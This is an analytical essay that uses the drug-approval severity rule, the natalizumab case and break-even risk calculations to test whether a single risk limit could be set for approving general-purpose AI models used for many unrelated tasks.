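# Accepting more risk for greater need: drug regulation's severity rule as a model for approving general-purpose AI

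## How drug regulators accept more risk for graver illness

Drug regulators decide which medicines companies may sell, for what purposes and on what terms. Every medicine can do harm, so regulators ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the answer depends heavily on the illness. They can approve a cancer drug that damages the bone marrow, but could not approve a headache pill with the same toxicity. Under this severity rule, regulators accept more risk and more uncertainty from a drug when the illness is graver and the alternatives are poorer. The rule is an appealing guide for deciding whether to release general-purpose AI, meaning a model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many unrelated tasks, because such models also bring both benefits and dangers. Whether the rule suits AI depends on what justifies it in medicine.

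### What approval means

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By then it has usually tested the drug in animals, in a small number of people to study dose and safety (phase 1), in patients to look for signs that the drug works (phase 2), and in larger controlled trials (phase 3). The application names an indication, which is the illness and patient group for which the company seeks approval. An indication must be specific, such as "adults with relapsing multiple sclerosis" rather than "diseases of the brain".

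US law requires the FDA to find a drug safe and effective under the conditions of use in its labelling before approving it. The company must prove effectiveness with "substantial evidence", a standard that covers both the quality and the quantity of the data. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that, because all drugs can have adverse effects, a company demonstrates safety by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. "Safe" in drug law therefore means safe enough for a particular purpose, and the same molecule can be safe for one illness and unsafe for another.

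Regulators use a benefit-risk assessment to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use and population. FDA reviewers follow a standard form that starts with the condition, its course and its effects on survival and daily life, then covers how well current treatments work and which patients they fail. The reviewers then assess the drug. They consider how large its benefit is, how certain they are of it, and whether the trials measured something patients care about. They also consider how severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, whether doctors can predict or monitor them, and what warnings or restrictions might reduce them. They record the uncertainties beside each entry, then weigh everything against the severity of the condition and the patients' unmet need, which means a serious condition for which no adequate treatment exists.

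The FDA has no formula for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, and describes the assessment as inevitably "a qualitative, subjective judgment". It doesn't publish, for example, what chance of liver failure an extra month of life would justify, though a break-even calculation can make such a trade explicit. The FDA also doesn't simply defer to what individual patients would choose. It will refuse a drug that would do more harm than good across the whole indicated population if nobody can tell in advance which patients would gain, even when some patients want it.

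### The rule in the legal texts

The FDA wrote the severity rule into its regulations on 21 October 1988, during the AIDS epidemic and ten days after protesters had surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Section 312.80 of *Drugs Intended to Treat Life-threatening and Severely-debilitating Illnesses* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 1988) commits the agency to "the broadest flexibility in applying the statutory standards" for these drugs, especially where no satisfactory alternative exists, while preserving appropriate guarantees of safety and effectiveness. The FDA justified this partly by arguing that a drug's benefits can be judged only in light of the disease it treats. It also reasoned that physicians and patients "are generally willing to accept greater risks or side effects" when the illness is life-threatening or severely debilitating.

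The FDA's 1988 rules cover drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases. A disease is life-threatening if death is likely unless something interrupts its course, or if it can kill and the drug's trials measure survival. It is severely debilitating if it causes major, irreversible damage to health. For drugs against such diseases, the FDA offers to meet the company after phase 1 and agree on phase 2 trials strong enough to support a decision on approval, so the company may not need a third phase. Under section 312.84, the agency then considers whether the benefits outweigh both the known and potential risks and "the need to answer remaining questions". It thus counts remaining uncertainty against the drug, and how much it tolerates depends partly on the severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives. The FDA may seek the company's agreement to further studies after approval.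 Ordinary protections, including informed consent, ethics review of trials and the reporting of adverse events, apply throughout.

Thirty-five years later, in its 2023 guidance, the FDA said that greater risk may be more acceptable where no therapy exists or where patients do not respond to the available ones. It is likely to tolerate less risk where many safer treatments exist, and for preventive medicines, since the people who take them may be healthy. For a serious disease with unmet need, it may also accept more uncertainty about benefit or risk. For a serious rare disease, it may accept smaller trials, because there are too few patients for large ones. The company must still meet the standard of substantial evidence that the drug works.

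Accelerated approval is the best-known product of this thinking. It allows early approval on indirect evidence of benefit, with further trials required afterwards. The evidence is often a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *21 CFR Part 314* limits the route to drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses, and the U.S. Code requires the evidence to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA accepts less direct proof under this route, but it still requires the benefit to exceed the risk on the available evidence, however serious the illness. Later trials have failed to confirm the benefit of some drugs approved this way.

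Europe separates these two questions more sharply. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) created the conditional marketing authorisation, a one-year renewable licence based on less complete clinical data than usual. It covers drugs for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, drugs for recognised public health emergencies, and "orphan" drugs for rare conditions. The expert committee that advises on the licence must find that the drug's benefit-risk balance is positive, that the applicant can probably supply the missing data, that the drug will meet an unmet need, and that the public health benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk from the missing data. The committee therefore weighs benefit against risk twice, once for the drug itself and once for approving it before the data are complete, and urgency cannot make up for failing the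 first test. After authorisation the company must finish its studies on a published timetable, and the patient leaflet must state that the licence is conditional.

The Commission defined unmet medical need in that regulation as a condition with no satisfactory authorised method of diagnosis, prevention or treatment, or one where the new drug would bring "major therapeutic advantage". The regulation covered severity separately, in its list of eligible diseases, and companies had to document it. In a draft guideline (EMA (2006)), the European Medicines Agency asked them to justify it with "objective and quantifiable medical or epidemiologic information", and said that a life-threatening disease is relatively easy to describe using mortality figures.

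The EU has since rewritten its medicines law. Parliament adopted the new package on 25 November 2026, and most of it will apply two years after it enters into force, according to the law firm summary *EU Pharma Package Approved* (Loyens & Loeff, 2026). Under the definition of unmet need that negotiators agreed, as set out in Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a drug must target a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease, and either no treatment has authorisation in the EU or the new drug offers a clinically meaningful improvement in efficacy, or in safety with comparable efficacy. A drug that meets an unmet need can earn up to a further year of protection from competitors, so companies have a financial reason to argue that their patients' illness is grave and their rivals' drugs inadequate. Sidley expects much to depend on how the EMA interprets "unmet need".

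### Natalizumab

Multiple sclerosis is a disease in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Many patients have bouts of numbness, weakness or lost vision, called relapses, and over the years many lose the ability to walk. Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, is an antibody that patients receive by monthly infusion. It keeps immune cells in the blood from entering the brain.

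The FDA granted accelerated approval to natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, on 23 November 2004, based on one year's results from two-year trials. The drug had cut relapses by about two-thirds compared with placebo. The labelling stated that its safety and effectiveness beyond one year were unknown.

Three months later, on 28 February 2005, the companies suspended sales and the FDA put the clinical trials on hold. Two trial patients who had taken natalizumab together with an older drug, interferon beta, had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), and one had died. PML is a brain infection caused by a virus that most adults carry without harm. It seldom appears unless the immune system is weakened, and it usually kills or severely disables. There was no specific treatment for it. Investigators soon found that another trial patient, who had taken the drug for Crohn's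 disease, an inflammation of the bowel, had also died of PML. Doctors had mistaken that patient's infection for a brain tumour.

Yousry and colleagues, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2006, re-examined the records of 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials, for an average of about eighteen months. They found no cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) beyond the three already known, and estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.2 to 2.8 per thousand, because there were only three cases. One good trial was unlikely to settle whether the drug carried a risk this small. The main placebo-controlled trial, AFFIRM, gave natalizumab to 627 people and saw no cases. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result is (0.999)^627, or about 53 per cent.

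By then AFFIRM had two-year results. Disability had lastingly worsened in 29 per cent of patients on placebo and 17 per cent of those on natalizumab. For every thousand patients treated over two years, roughly 120 avoided a lasting worsening and about one contracted PML. A step on a disability scale is a much smaller loss than death, but the benefit was about a hundred times as frequent as PML and the disease keeps taking function away, so a patient could reasonably choose the drug. Many patients said so to the expert committee that advised the FDA in March 2006, some of them in person. The committee voted unanimously to recommend bringing natalizumab back.

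It returned on 5 June 2006 under restricted distribution, a condition of approval that limits a drug to registered prescribers, pharmacies or patients. Doctors, infusion centres and patients had to enrol, nurses had to check for new symptoms before each infusion, and doctors had to reassess patients at set intervals. The FDA told doctors to use the drug alone, without other immune-modifying treatments, and generally to reserve it for patients who had not responded adequately to other therapies or could not tolerate them.

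Bloomgren and colleagues, in the New England Journal of Medicine, counted 212 cases among about 99,600 treated patients by early 2012, or 2.1 per thousand, twice the first estimate. The risk varied widely between patients. It was at most 0.09 per thousand for those without antibodies to the virus, and about 11 per thousand for those with antibodies, earlier immunosuppressive treatment and more than two years on the drug. Doctors could now test for the antibodies and advise each patient on their own risk. Natalizumab stayed on the market even though its measured risk was higher than the one that had first led to its suspension.

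If a hay fever drug caused brain infections at the original rate of 1 in 1,000, a million users would suffer about a thousand infections, many of them fatal, in return for relief from sneezing that existing antihistamines already provide. Restricting the drug's distribution would not make it acceptable, because no group of hay fever patients is ill enough to justify the risk. Regulators and companies have given up products over far lower rates of harm. RotaShield, a vaccine against a diarrhoeal virus in infants, left the US market in 1999 after investigators linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one or two of every 10,000 infants vaccinated. The infants were healthy, and the virus killed only a few dozen children a year in the United States. In poor countries it killed hundreds of thousands, and some public health experts argued that the vaccine would have been well worth using there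 despite the same risk.

### What the rule needs in order to work

Regulators could handle natalizumab this way because five conditions held. The legal texts mostly take them for granted.

Regulators can accept more risk for graver illness only if a drug has a defined use, because severity is a property of an illness. Without an indication, reviewers would have had nothing to weigh against natalizumab's risk of PML. The manufacturers had to apply again to sell the drug for Crohn's disease. The FDA approved that use in 2008, with restrictions, but European regulators refused because they were not convinced that the benefit to Crohn's patients justified the risk. Doctors can still prescribe an approved drug off-label, for something other than its indication, but the regulator's assessment of benefit and risk doesn't cover that use.

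The drug must also have a measured benefit. The figure of 120 in a thousand came from a randomised comparison with placebo, and it made a risk of 1 in 1,000 look small. Accelerated approval temporarily loosens this condition and requires further trials to compensate. For the FDA, evidence that patients would accept a drug's risks cannot make up for a lack of substantial evidence that it works.

The person who takes the risk must be the patient who stands to gain, and must consent to it. The 1988 appeal to patients' willingness to accept risk gets its moral force from this condition. Someone with multiple sclerosis who accepts a small chance of PML, a serious brain infection, to keep walking is risking her own health for her own benefit. For opioids and drugs against contagious disease, the FDA also counts risks to people other than the patient, but it treats these as special circumstances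 that call for wider public health considerations.

Approving a drug for a grave illness means little if anyone with a mild one can buy it, so someone has to control access at the point of use. A doctor confirms the diagnosis, considers what else the patient has tried and writes the prescription. For natalizumab, the enrolment scheme added a check before every infusion. Without such controls, the patients taking a drug gradually come to differ from those for whom the regulator judged it worthwhile, and the original assessment no longer applies to how the drug is used.

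Finally, someone must be able to withdraw the product. Regulators who approve a drug on limited evidence rely on being able to reverse the decision if later evidence is unfavourable. For this reason, European conditional authorisations come up for renewal every year, and the FDA keeps reassessing drugs after approval, though it rarely withdraws one. Natalizumab was easy to withdraw because it came from a single supplier, patients received it in clinics once a month, and no one could make it at home once the companies halted shipments.

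## The arithmetic that ties acceptable risk to severity

A patient with a year to live has less to lose from a dangerous drug than a patient with forty years ahead, and often more to gain. We can measure how much this matters by calculating each patient's break-even risk, which is the probability of harm at which expected losses equal expected gains.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a patient can expect V0 quality-adjusted life-years without a drug. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by how good the person's health is in it, so a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with a painful illness might count as 0.6. If the patient takes the drug and nothing goes wrong, they can expect V1. With probability r, however, the drug kills them at once and they get nothing. The expected value of taking it is therefore (1 − r) × V1, and the patient gains on average if this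 exceeds V0:

r < 1 − V0/V1

A patient with an otherwise untreatable cancer might expect one QALY without the drug and three with it (V0 = 1, V1 = 3). The break-even risk is 1 − 1/3, or about 67 per cent. Someone with a minor ailment might expect 40 QALYs untreated and 40.1 with the drug, a gain of about five weeks of healthy life spread over decades. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/40.1, or about 0.25 per cent.

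The first limit is roughly 270 times the second. The formula can be written as (V1 − V0)/V1, the gain divided by what the patient puts at risk. The cancer patient gains twenty times as much as the other patient and puts about a thirteenth as much at risk. Having less to lose raises the limit even when the gains are equal. A drug that adds 0.1 QALYs justifies a risk of up to 9 per cent for someone who expects only one QALY without it, against 0.25 per cent for someone who expects 40. But if a drug does nothing for the patient, V1 equals V0 and the break-even risk is zero, however grave the illness.

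Many harms aren't fatal. If the harm leaves the patient with Vh QALYs instead of none, the limit rises to (V1 − V0)/(V1 − Vh), because the patient loses fewer QALYs.

### Why regulators stay far below it

The formula gives a generous upper bound on the acceptable chance of immediate death. The 0.25 per cent limit for the minor ailment would permit a drug that killed one user in 1,000, which no regulator would allow for hay fever. The formula assumes that the drug is certain to work and that the patient has no other treatment and cares only about the average outcome. The table relaxes these assumptions for both patients.

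| Assumption | Grave illness (V0 = 1, V1 = 3) | Minor ailment (V0 = 40, V1 = 40.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as it stands | 67% | 0.25% |
| Drug works only half the time | 50% | 0.12% |
| Existing treatment already gives half the gain | 33% | 0.12% |
| Patient is averse to risk | 42% | 0.12% |
| All three together | 10% | 0.03% |

In the third row, V0 is what the patient can expect from the existing treatment, so it rises to 2 in the grave case and 40.05 in the mild one. In the fourth row, the patient values life-years by their square root, so later years add less than earlier ones and gambling with one's remaining life looks worse. In the last row, if the new drug fails, the patient falls back on the existing treatment.

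The limit is higher when the alternatives are poorer, which is why the severity rule includes alternatives as well as severity. Even after all three corrections, the gravely ill patient can reasonably accept a risk more than 300 times higher than the other patient can. The corrections change this ratio much less than they change the limits, so the formula is more useful for comparing illnesses than for setting a limit for any one illness.

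Regulators also have reason for caution because they don't know r either. With natalizumab, the trial data were compatible with a risk of PML nearly three times the best estimate. To be confident that a drug's risk is below the limit, a regulator has to compare the limit with the upper end of the estimated range.

### How much proof to demand

The formula assumes V1 is known, but regulators have to learn from trials whether a drug works. A misleading result can lead them to approve a useless drug (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). Trial designers conventionally allow a useless drug at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, whether the trial is for pancreatic cancer or diabetes.

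In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the false-positive rate would be if trial designers instead minimised the total expected harm to patients. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a probability to each possibility and a level of harm to each mistake, then looks for the choice with the lowest expected harm. They assumed a 50% chance that a drug improves the average outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation, and a 50% chance that it has no benefit and causes side effects.

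Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the harm of each wrong decision using the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which rates loss of health on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death). They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, the average burden of adverse effects of medical treatment implied by the study's data. They set the harm of rejecting a drug that works at the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, they added the year's deaths from the disease to the years its patients lived with disability, weighted by the degree of disability, and divided the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.

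The expected cost of a trial is then:

½ × (N × c1 × α + n × c1) + ½ × (N × c2 × β + n × γ × N × c2)

Here N is the number of people with the disease, n is the number of participants in each arm of the trial, c1 and c2 are the harms per patient from a wrong approval and a wrong rejection, and α and β are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The first bracket covers a useless drug, which harms the trial participants who take it and, if it is approved, patients as well. The second covers a drug that works. Rejecting it harms everyone with the disease, and so does delay, which grows with each extra participant at a rate γ that Montazerhodjat and Lo set at 0.00004. They then found the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total for 25 leading causes of death, including the following.

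| Disease | Severity | Optimal false-positive rate | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal significance threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. On this analysis, the conventional 2.5 per cent is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

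Let q be the probability that the drug works, given the trial results. Approving it has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c1 per patient and rejecting it has an expected loss of q × c2, so approval is better when q exceeds c1/(c1 + c2). This threshold is 0.07/0.78, or about 9 per cent, for pancreatic cancer and about 58 per cent for prostate cancer. The analysis therefore favours approving a pancreatic cancer drug that probably doesn't work, as long as its chance of working is above about 9 per cent. If half the drugs tested work, about 22 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that pass would be useless, compared with about 3 per cent under a conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a good drug.

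The weak point is c2, the harm assigned to a wrong rejection. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it equal to the whole severity of the disease, which in effect assumes that a drug that works is a cure, but many cancer drugs extend life by only months. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c2 would fall to about 0.07 and the drug would need roughly an even chance of working.

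The same research group later addressed this in a study of late-stage cancers. It assumed that a working drug extends a patient's remaining life by 30 per cent, about five months for pancreatic cancer, and that only 35 per cent of drugs entering such trials work. The optimal rate was still 26.6 per cent for pancreatic cancer, 47.9 per cent for brain cancer and 23.3 per cent for late-stage prostate cancer. For one trial in early-stage prostate cancer, it was 0.9 per cent.

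The direction of the result is therefore fairly robust, but the exact rates depend on the assumptions. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the starting probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 per cent, the optimal false-positive rate rose from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. In the later analysis, lowering that probability from 35 to 20 per cent cut the optimal rate for brain cancer from 48 to 19 per cent. The group also found that if useless drugs had no toxic effects, the best policy would be to approve most candidates after minimal testing. How far severity justifies accepting weaker proof therefore depends on how much harm a useless product does, which also has to be estimated. The group acknowledged that high false-positive rates could encourage companies to develop marginal drugs, and suggested approvals that expire unless later data confirm the benefit.

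The FDA has not adopted severity-based error rates as a general rule. In January 2026 it published a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, that recommends ways to define success in Bayesian trials. According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies may calibrate a trial to the usual 2.5 per cent error rate, rely on the probability that the benefit exceeds a meaningful threshold, or base success on a weighing of benefits and risks. A company that took the last route could argue for a standard of proof that reflects severity.

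### Measuring what patients will accept

A formula based on expected QALYs gives the risk a patient would accept if they cared only about the average outcome. Researchers can also ask patients directly, usually through a discrete-choice survey. Respondents see pairs of hypothetical treatments that differ in several features, such as how much they help and how often they kill, and choose one from each pair. From many such choices, analysts can estimate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a treatment's appeal. If a given improvement adds b and each percentage point of mortality risk subtracts c, respondents will on average accept up to b/c percentage points of risk for that improvement. This limit is called the maximum acceptable risk.

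In one such survey, 651 people with multiple sclerosis weighed treatments that could reduce relapses and delay disability. To have one relapse instead of four and delay progression by five years instead of three, they would accept an annual risk of 0.38 per cent of death or disability from PML, 0.39 per cent of death from liver failure, or 0.48 per cent of death from leukaemia. Over ten years, a 0.38 per cent annual risk adds up to about 3.7 per cent.

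These patients were willing to accept a greater risk than natalizumab was first estimated to pose. PML kills about 20 per cent of those who contract it and seriously disables 40 per cent of the survivors, according to figures in *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*. About half of all cases therefore end in death or serious disability, so the patients' limit corresponds to a roughly 0.7 per cent annual risk of contracting PML. The estimate from the trials was about a tenth of that, though the benefits in the survey were hypothetical and not matched to natalizumab's.

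The best-known survey for a regulator concerned obesity. The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which reviews medical devices, sponsored a discrete-choice study of 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30. The researchers used the answers to build a tool that estimates either the minimum weight loss patients would require from a device with given risks or the maximum risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. Even a risk-tolerant patient would require a loss of about 10 per cent of body weight, lasting five years, to accept a device with a 0.01 per cent risk of death.

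That is far more cautious than the break-even formula implies. Someone with 40 QALYs ahead loses, on average, about a day and a half of healthy life to a 0.01 per cent risk of death. If losing the weight improved their health by only one hundredth of the scale for five years, they would gain 0.05 QALYs, or about 18 days. Part of the gap may arise because respondents were also weighing the devices' side effects and other features. The rest suggests that people dislike a small chance of dying from a treatment more than the average loss implies.

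The FDA's device centre had the study's results when it approved a weight-loss device. Nobody can say how much they influenced the decision, according to *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, an account from RTI, the research institute that worked on the study. *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments* reports that the FDA's drug reviewers have relied more on qualitative evidence. European regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* said that companies seldom submit patient preference studies and that regulators don't systematically consider them.

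Some survey evidence suggests that sicker patients accept more risk. The multiple sclerosis respondents accepted much more than the obesity respondents did, though the two surveys offered different benefits and one measured an annual risk. Neurology Reviews' *What Therapy-Related Risks Can Patients With MS Tolerate?* (2017) reported that, in a large national survey, older and more disabled patients with multiple sclerosis were found to be possibly more tolerant of drug risks. This fits the formula, because those patients have less to lose. But an international draft guideline, issued in the United States as FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, cautions that severe illness can make patients either more or less tolerant of a drug's risks. Regulators therefore have to check whether sicker patients are more tolerant, and surveys can test, disease by disease, the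 FDA's 1988 claim about what patients "are generally willing to accept."

### What the formula takes for granted

The break-even formula assumes that one person is deciding about their own body and knows the odds. Each of these assumptions can fail, and each failure changes the answer in a different way.

No single limit on risk suits every decision-maker. Suppose a drug gives every survivor three QALYs and kills 30 per cent of those who take it. A patient who expects one QALY without it should take it, since 0.7 × 3 is 2.1. A patient who expects 2.5 should refuse. A regulator who averaged the two patients' prognoses would calculate a limit of 42 per cent and approve the drug for both, although the second would expect to do worse on it. Patients' limits also differ with their attitudes to risk. Cleveland Clinic's *A Window Into Patients' Perceptions of the Risks of Multiple Sclerosis Therapies*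 quotes two neurologists commenting on research into patients' views of risk. They were concerned that so many patients seemed averse to any risk at all, even for a reasonable benefit. A drug regulator can approve a product that suits only some patients because doctors then help each patient decide. Without that step, whoever sets the limit is deciding for people who would have chosen differently.

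V0, V1 and r must also describe the same person. For someone who is exposed to a product's harms but gains nothing from it, V1 equals V0, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1, or zero. A planner could still add up everyone's gains and losses and find a positive total, but acting on that total requires a judgment about whether some people may be put at risk for the benefit of others. The patient's willingness to risk her own life can't settle that question.

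Overestimating V1 raises the limit, and the proportional error is largest where the benefit is small. If the minor-ailment drug adds 0.01 QALYs instead of 0.1, the break-even risk falls tenfold, from 0.25 to 0.025 per cent. If the cancer patient gains 0.2 QALYs instead of two, it falls only fourfold, from 67 to 17 per cent. Where nobody has measured V1, the limit rests on a guess, usually made by a company that wants to sell the product.

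The formula depends only on each person's chance of harm, so it gives the same limit whether the harms occur separately or all at once. If a drug kills one user in 1,000 independently, there will be about a thousand deaths among a million users, give or take a few dozen. After the first deaths, the regulator can stop sales long before the total is reached, as the FDA and the companies did with natalizumab after two cases of PML. Suppose instead that there is one chance in 1,000 that a shared flaw kills all million users together. Each user's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but the regulator gets no early warning, and withdrawing the product afterwards protects nobody. A regulator who relies on being able to reverse an approval should therefore set a much lower limit for harms that occur together.

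## One model, many uses: what would be approved, and for what

The break-even calculation starts from what a person can expect without the product. For a drug, the regulator learns this from the indication. Adults with relapsing multiple sclerosis, for example, share a disease with a known usual course, a short list of other treatments, and outcomes that a trial can measure. The users of a general-purpose model share none of this. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, has more than 1 billion users. The same model may translate a menu for one of them, edit a cover letter for another and answer a third who has chest pain. No single level of severity describes all these users, so the severity rule can't produce a limit for the model.

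A developer could propose a broad indication, such as "adults who need help with writing or information", but that is no more specific than "diseases of the brain". A long list of narrow indications would be specific enough, but each would need its own evidence. OpenAI has already objected to this in medicine. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) warned that the FDA's habit of evaluating devices disease by disease could lead it to request performance data for every potential disease, which OpenAI called neither feasible nor necessary. People also use these models in fields other than health.

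### What a regulator needs before it can approve anything

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether the FDA's method could work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling it. Companies run trials to the FDA's standard because they can't sell the drug otherwise, and the FDA can refine that standard because every new drug has to meet it.

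Carpenter and Ezell list what has made this possible for medicines. The regulator can identify the product, a molecule, and the firms that make it. Scientists know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each occurs. The regulator can see when a firm is running trials, and a firm would struggle to develop and sell a medicine in secret, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products. The industry is small enough to watch, and doctors and other health professionals do some of the enforcement.

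The severity rule depends most on having an identifiable product. Regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. An AI model, however, can change after release. A company can alter its abilities or behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. The company can also put the model inside software that lets it run programs, browse the web or work for hours unsupervised. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the risk, and that nobody has settled which changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

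This doubt has deepened since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, ChatGPT and the company's agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's computer, run on the same models but with different tools. By June 2026 agents produced 64 per cent of the combined output among OpenAI's enterprise customers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported a similar split in the June edition of its Economic Index, which rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how much the AI decided on its own. Sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in its chat and office products, and the gap was still 0.26 when Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on its Sonnet models. The median blog post took 13 rounds in chat and a single human prompt in Claude Code. A regulator who approved "Sonnet" would therefore be approving at least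 two products, one of which people supervise much less. The ratings don't show how much more dangerous the agent is, because they measure only autonomy and come from an automated classifier.

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold determines who must file the paperwork, but it is a poor test of whether the risk has changed, because much fine-tuning uses far less computing power and adding tools requires no training.

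Other doubts have eased a little. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell described developers as reluctant to share information and inconsistent in what they documented. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. But Carpenter and Ezell worried most about measurement and the enforcement of rigorous tests. Drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined harms, and no comparable indicators exist for catastrophic risks from AI. The spread of agents makes measurement harder, since a regulator who tests a model in a chat window may learn little about how it behaves with access to a company's files.

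Carpenter and Ezell did not conclude that approval is impossible. The American law of 1906 let federal officials act against bad medicines already on sale but gave them no veto over new ones, and Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Drug regulators learned their methods over decades, and AI regulators might do the same, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms could occur before regulators have learned enough. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval regulation for frontier models, also lists groundwork that should come first.

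### What people use the models for

If a regulator had to set one tolerance for a whole model, it would need to know what people do with it. OpenAI has published estimates of this since 2025. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from accounts that individuals manage, but leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so it understates technical work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes its global shares: 28.8 per cent of messages sought practical guidance, 28.1 per cent concerned writing and 7.5 per cent were self-expression, such as small talk, role play or personal reflection. Work accounted for 37.3 per cent. OpenAI's researchers had put the work share at 27 per cent in 2025, as cited in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI counted 7.8 per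 cent of messages as making or analysing images and other media.

A message's topic is a poor guide to how much depends on the answer. Requests for help with writing include birthday verses and appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. OpenAI counts more than 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages as being about healthcare. Nearly 2 million messages a week are about health insurance, but the company also describes a woman in San Francisco who entered her mother's symptoms after her mother suddenly lost vision, and received a warning of a possible stroke.

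Some studies come closer to measuring the stakes. Anthropic examined about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 38,000 of them, or 6 per cent, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. According to the University of Michigan, 27 per cent of these, or about 1.6 per cent of all the conversations, concerned health and wellness. Some users asked about medication doses or infant care, and some said they had come to Claude because they couldn't afford a professional.

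Anthropic has also let outside researchers study its data, including Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, which examined how consequential the tasks were in about 250,000 consumer-plan conversations from April and May 2026. The lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* gives a finer breakdown of the conversations that contained a task to act on. High-stakes tasks, with potentially substantial professional, legal, financial or personal consequences, made up 12 per cent. Another 44 per cent were consequential, about 20 per cent had small and easily reversible effects, and about 24 per cent fell in between.

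A high-stakes task differs from a grave illness. Someone who asks a model to draft a will or reorganise their debts may have a great deal to lose and could hire a lawyer instead, and both facts lower the break-even risk. The severity rule would favour a high-stakes use only if the model helps and the person would otherwise go without help, as may be true of the Claude users who couldn't afford a professional.

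### Three ways to set one limit

Suppose, in the rule's favour, that a conversation's benefit does rise with its stakes. The table combines the Stanford shares with an invented benefit for each class, expressed as an equivalent amount of healthy life, since nobody has measured the real benefits. Suppose also that the only harm is a small chance that a conversation leads to the user's death, and that this chance is the same for every task. A user with 40 healthy years ahead has about 21 million minutes to lose, so a conversation worth one minute of healthy life justifies a risk of death of up to one in 21 million.

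| Task | Share of conversations | Assumed benefit | Break-even deaths per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 12% | 1 day | 68 |
| Consequential | 44% | 1 hour | 2.9 |
| In between | 24% | 10 minutes | 0.5 |
| Small and reversible | 20% | 1 minute | 0.05 |
| Average of all | 100% | 3 hours 22 minutes | 9.6 |

A regulator who set the limit by the gravest use would allow up to 68 deaths per million conversations. The 120,000 high-stakes conversations would account for about 8 of those deaths, and their benefits would just offset them. The other 880,000 would account for about 60 deaths, in return for benefits worth 1.4 lives. The limit would still be 68 if only one conversation in a million were high-stakes, so a developer would need only a single urgent use to win generous terms for all the others. That would be like letting a company sell a toxic leukaemia drug for hay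 fever because it works for leukaemia.

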